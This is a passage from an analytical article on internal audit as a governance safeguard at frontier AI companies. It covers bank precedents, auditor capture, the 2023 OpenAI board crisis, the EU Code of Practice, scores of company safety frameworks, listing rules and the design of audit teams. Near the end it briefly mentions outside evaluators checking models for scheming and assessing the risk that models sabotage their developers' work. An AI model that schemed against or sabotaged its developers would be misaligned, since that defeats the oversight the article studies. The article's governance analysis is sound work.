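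The case of the Swiss bank UBS is a more direct warning about internal audit. In 2007 the bank suffered losses on American mortgages that almost brought it down. According to Arndorfer and Minto, its internal auditors had found weak controls at the desk that traded the mortgage investments, but took months to finalise their report, and the delay proved critical. Schuett hopes internal auditors would find such problems at an AI company, but they would also have to report them quickly. An AI company could release a model in the time UBS took to finish its report, which supports his remark in the preprint that an audit report can be just an email.

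Other critics think the model can do harm by making people complacent. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", in a passage quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*. Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017) found that British financial institutions lacked a common understanding of the three lines, so they did some work twice and some not at all. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) describes tensions between the lines and says that efforts to fix the model have not always changed how people behave. Banks have had these problems despite years of practice and close supervision, so a young AI company should not expect to do better at its first attempt.

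Arndorfer and Minto propose keeping the model and adding a fourth line, made up of external auditors and government supervisors who exchange information with the internal auditors. This fits Schuett's view that internal and external audits complement each other, but it also means that an internal audit team alone would be a weaker safeguard than the one banks have.

### Capture and the case for regulation

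The article's new objection is that senior management can capture the auditors. Schuett accepts that executives often find informal ways to influence a team that is independent on paper, and calls this an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function. Jiang and colleagues report that, in practice, the head of internal audit negotiates the team's work with management as well as the board. Executives could use these negotiations to steer auditors away from a subject, without having to change any findings.

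Some conditions that make auditors effective may also make them easier to capture. The lessons from IT auditing include getting support from senior management and building trust with the people under audit. Carcello and colleagues found greater reductions in perceived risk at companies that use internal audit to train future managers. Auditors who hope to join management soon may understand the business well, but they also have a reason not to antagonize managers they may soon work for.

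Schuett replies that external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards should complement internal audit. Outsiders could notice a problem that captured internal auditors had ignored. But executives may also gain influence over the outsiders if they choose and pay them. The reply is stronger if the board hires the outsiders, or if a regulator can demand to see their findings.

This may be part of why Schuett does not want to rely on voluntary adoption. He argues that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that governments will eventually need to regulate frontier AI, perhaps by requiring an internal audit function, among other things. In other industries, the law often states this duty as a general principle and leaves the details to guidelines, as with banks in the EU. A legal duty would make it harder for executives to abolish an inconvenient audit team, but they could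 still staff it with people who cause no trouble unless a regulator also checked the quality of its work.

### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

Schuett gives only one example of a serious information gap at an AI company, the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days after staff protests and a public outcry, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Schuett cites a report that the directors felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. He advises readers to treat this with caution and says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

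In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

OpenAI disputed this account. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI had earlier said the review found that trust had broken down and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them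 without believing that a particular product is dangerous.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another director who voted for the dismissal, testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged relying on second-hand knowledge.

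Whether a model went through the required safety process is a factual question that an audit team with access to the records could have answered without relying on Altman, Murati or Sutskever. The team could also have checked who owned the startup fund. The board would then have had proper evidence if the allegations were true, perhaps early enough to demand changes instead of dismissing anyone, and the auditors could have told the directors if the claims were false or exaggerated.

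It is much less clear that better evidence would have changed how the crisis ended. The board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not uphold the decision once most of the staff threatened to leave. To be independent, the auditors would also have had to report to only three of the board's six members, because the other three, including Altman, were OpenAI executives.

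## How companies, regulators and researchers have taken it up

### The EU's Code of Practice

Schuett wanted governments to eventually require internal audit by law, and the European Union has moved in that direction. In July 2025, it published a Code of Practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

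In Commitment 8, signatories agree to divide responsibility for these risks into four jobs. The jobs follow the Three Lines Model closely, although the text does not name it. The executives who run research and products own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work but must not also run research or products. A board committee or similar body oversees both. The fourth job is to give that body assurance that the company's risk management is adequate.

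The Code gives companies a lot of freedom over who does the fourth job, assurance. It lists internal auditors among the people who might have a role "if available". It also describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be good enough: someone such as a chief audit executive is responsible for assurance, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and, where appropriate, by outside assurance. At smaller companies, the board itself can assess risk management from time to time.

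The Code gives internal audit as an example but does not require it. The glossary does not define "internal audit" or "equivalent". Commitment 8 also lacks the IIA's safeguards for internal audit, such as the board's say over appointing and removing the chief audit executive. A company could plausibly argue that a safety team reporting to the board was equivalent, though Schuett would probably put such a team in the second line. However, signatories must give whoever provides assurance suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. They must also describe the division of responsibilities in the safety framework they submit to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can at least see who is responsible for assurance.

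All this resembles Schuett's proposal, but the drafters may not have got it from him, since banks had used the three lines model for years before he wrote about AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* credits Schuett as among the first to argue for internal audit at AI companies. It describes the Code as reinforcing the move towards internal audit, but doesn't claim that his work led to the Code.

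### What companies promise in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the commitments in twelve AI companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise.

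Companies scored poorly on internal audit. Microsoft got the highest score because its framework was subject to "independent internal audit", but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised internal audits of compliance with its policy, which would not show whether the policy works. Anthropic mentioned independent validation of its risk assessments but did not say that an audit team would do it.

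| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, Nvidia, Magic and Naver also got 0% for internal audit. G42's scores call for some caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so the zeros for Amazon, Meta and Nvidia mean that these companies have not publicly committed their auditors to checking the most severe AI risks. All three appeared to have an audit team when Schuett checked in 2023, and those teams might check these risks anyway or might work only on the accounts. Companies with high scores can also break their promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a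 document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations.

The study does offer some evidence that Schuett's proposal is feasible. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each governance criterion would score 75% for governance, while the median company scored 20%. This gap was the largest among the study's four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance mostly requires adopting other industries' existing practices, whereas analysing AI risks may require methods that don't exist yet. Internal audit depends on both, because auditors will struggle to judge the risk analysis without agreed criteria.

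Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, still mentions independent internal audit and board oversight without specifying what the auditors will examine. The change log lists new risk categories and adjustments to new laws but does not mention audit. Executives or their delegates still make the final decision on releasing a model.

Anthropic also published a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for Stelling and colleagues to score. They note that the new version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Google DeepMind used to state in its framework that its safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. It later changed the wording to "may be updated if deemed necessary". These changes matter to Schuett's proposal because he wanted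 auditors to check whether companies keep their promises, which is hard when a company has only said what it "may" do.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The fines give boards a reason to have someone check compliance, but they also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

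### Stock-exchange rules

Schuett hoped the labs would set up audit teams as they grew into established corporations. The frontier developers Anthropic and xAI have since taken steps towards listing on the stock market, xAI as part of SpaceX, which it merged with in February 2026. Only some exchanges require listed companies to have an internal audit function.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Companies have had a year after listing to comply, but Dunshee (2026), in *IPOs*, reports that the exchange wants to extend this to five years. The Securities and Exchange Commission published the proposal for comment in August 2026. New companies had complained that they were too busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff to build a good audit team in a year. The exchange argues that other rules protect investors in the meantime,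 including the assessments of internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those rules are mostly about financial reporting, so they would do little to address the risks Schuett has in mind. Five years is also a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when the exchange made its proposal.

Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. It withdrew a proposed requirement that had drawn many objections, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains an application to list on Nasdaq, and SpaceX's *S-1/A* sets out plans to list on Nasdaq and Nasdaq's Texas exchange. Nasdaq's rules will therefore not force either AI company to set up the internal audit function Schuett argued for.

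SpaceX does not list internal audit among the main duties of its planned audit committee. The committee would oversee the financial statements, legal compliance and the outside accountants, though the board can give it other work. It would start with two directors, both independent under Nasdaq's definition. Elon Musk is both chief executive and chairman, and only a majority of one class of shares can remove him from the board. The other directors could not remove him even if an audit team reporting to the committee brought them damning evidence.

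Anthropic's board might be a better one for auditors to report to. A trust run by people with no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Those directors would not owe their seats to the executives, so they might be more willing to act on bad news. However, the chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president, so a chief audit executive would need to be able to meet the other directors without her, as the IIA recommends.

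A New York Stock Exchange listing would not have guaranteed an internal audit of AI risks either. The exchange requires ongoing assessments of risk management and internal controls, but its rule does not mention AI and lets companies contract the work out to anyone except their own independent auditor. At companies as large as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, what internal auditors examine matters more than whether the company has them. All three trade on Nasdaq, which does not require audit teams, and set them up anyway. Their safety frameworks do not mention internal audit.

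### Where employees can take a concern

Schuett suggested that employees worried about a model could go to the internal auditors. The companies with the clearest arrangements have mostly chosen other channels. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who also approved decisions to train or release models. Complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

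Anthropic's complaint process protects employees in some ways that Schuett's proposal does not, but the officer who first hears a complaint may have approved the decision it concerns. An auditor would not have that conflict. The exception for complaints about the officer helps only if the employee knows who was responsible.

Microsoft lets employees report concerns about its framework through its general reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. G42 also offers anonymous reporting. xAI's framework protects employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This gives them an outside body to report to if the board itself is the problem, which an internal audit team cannot provide. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but, according to Stelling and colleagues, contains no promise to protect employees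 from retaliation.

The EU Code encourages similar protections. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include reporting channels that employees use and no retaliation against people who tell the authorities about severe risks. The experts who led the drafting also urged the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers.

Employees of listed companies have another way to raise concerns. Under a federal rule cited in the NYSE's governance standards, a listed company's audit committee must have a procedure for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. But the rule is about accounting and auditing, so an engineer who thinks a model is deceiving its testers might not think to go to the audit committee, and the committee might not know what to do with the complaint.

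### Choices in setting up a team

A company that wants an internal audit team can start from Schuett's 2023 blueprint. Francesca Gomez and four co-authors examine the design in more detail in the December 2025 proposal mentioned above. They compare options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors should be allowed to see. Their ratings draw on auditing standards and examples from elsewhere, so they are informed judgements about what would happen at an AI company.

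Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing a model, for example by checking whether tests of its abilities reflect what it can really do, gives the most direct evidence of danger. But it is expensive, and the findings go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Findings from audits of systems, such as access controls and misuse monitoring, stay valid longer, and auditors can use established methods from IT auditing. However, these audits can show that a company would notice an attack without showing how often attacks succeed.

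Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, since they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss failures in practice when the documents look sound. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but failed to fix known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017. A new audit team would be tempted to start with decision-making because it is easy to audit, but should probably also test a few of the underlying controls.

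A company can staff its internal audit function with its own employees, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two. Its own staff can work inside its security systems and follow up on problems over time, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm can start quickly and has auditing experience, but it may know little about the company's models, and giving it sensitive information creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. This arrangement needs a clear division of responsibilities, but it lets the company keep its most sensitive material with its own auditors.

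A company can outsource its internal audit at first and bring the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI company could do the same, but it would have to share its secrets most widely at the start, when it has the least experience of doing so safely.

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two or three of them. More frequent audits would take up a lot of the safety teams' time. Gomez and colleagues would keep yearly audits for things that change slowly and add quicker reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They say even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the time between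 releases. Schuett estimates two to four weeks for a typical audit, which looks optimistic by comparison.

Software could check some controls continuously, such as whether the company is logging access to its models. This would spare employees repeated requests for documents. But the software would be costly to build, and someone would have to audit it.

Auditors can look at organisation charts and policies with little security risk, but these show only what a company intends to do. Internal procedures describe how the safeguards are supposed to work, and incident records and interviews show whether they do. Technical material, including system logs and the models themselves, gives the best evidence about the models but is the most dangerous to leak. Auditors who cannot see this material should tell the board that the assurance they can give is limited.

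Labs can let outsiders examine such material without handing it over. OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited access for a fixed period to the internal reasoning of two models, so that it could look for signs of scheming. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing another model, but had no access to that model's weights (its numerical parameters). METR could still assess whether the tests were well designed, though not how the model behaved. Much of what Schuett wants internal auditors to find out is whether a lab's tests are well designed.

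### Internal or external auditors

Other proposals put more weight on external auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper, argues for external audits, and the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed verifiers. The main argument for using outsiders is that internal auditors report to the board, and the public learns only what the company decides to publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, people outside the company cannot tell a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one that makes impressive promises. Internal audit helps with this only if a regulator can see the reports.

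Internal auditors can see more than outside auditors with less risk of a leak, and they are there all year. An outside auditor might find a flaw in March and not return until the following March, whereas an internal team could check in April whether anyone had fixed it. This matters more now that companies use new models heavily internally, because some of the risk arises before there is a release to audit.

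External auditors are usually more independent than internal ones, but less so if the company picks and pays them or also buys consulting from them. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. An external audit on those terms has much the same capture problem as an internal one. Licensing could help if verifiers that went easy on their clients risked losing their licences.

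External audits can also be narrow. Anthropic's policy promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Internal auditors with a broader mandate could assess whether the procedures were any good. Schuett sees the two as complements, which seems right here, because outsiders could check that the internal auditors are doing their job, and the internal auditors could make sure the company doesn't ignore the outsiders' findings.

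Anthropic has tried something similar, pairing its own analysis of the risk that its models might sabotage its work with an external review by METR. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. METR could identify weaknesses in the argument, but it had to trust the company on many of the facts. An independent internal team could have checked those facts for METR.

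A 2025 proposal for a government-run AGI project includes an inspector general. In American government agencies, inspectors general work inside the organisation they audit and have wide access to its records, but they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. If a company's board ignored the internal auditors Schuett proposes, they would have nowhere else to take their findings unless the law gave them a route to a regulator.
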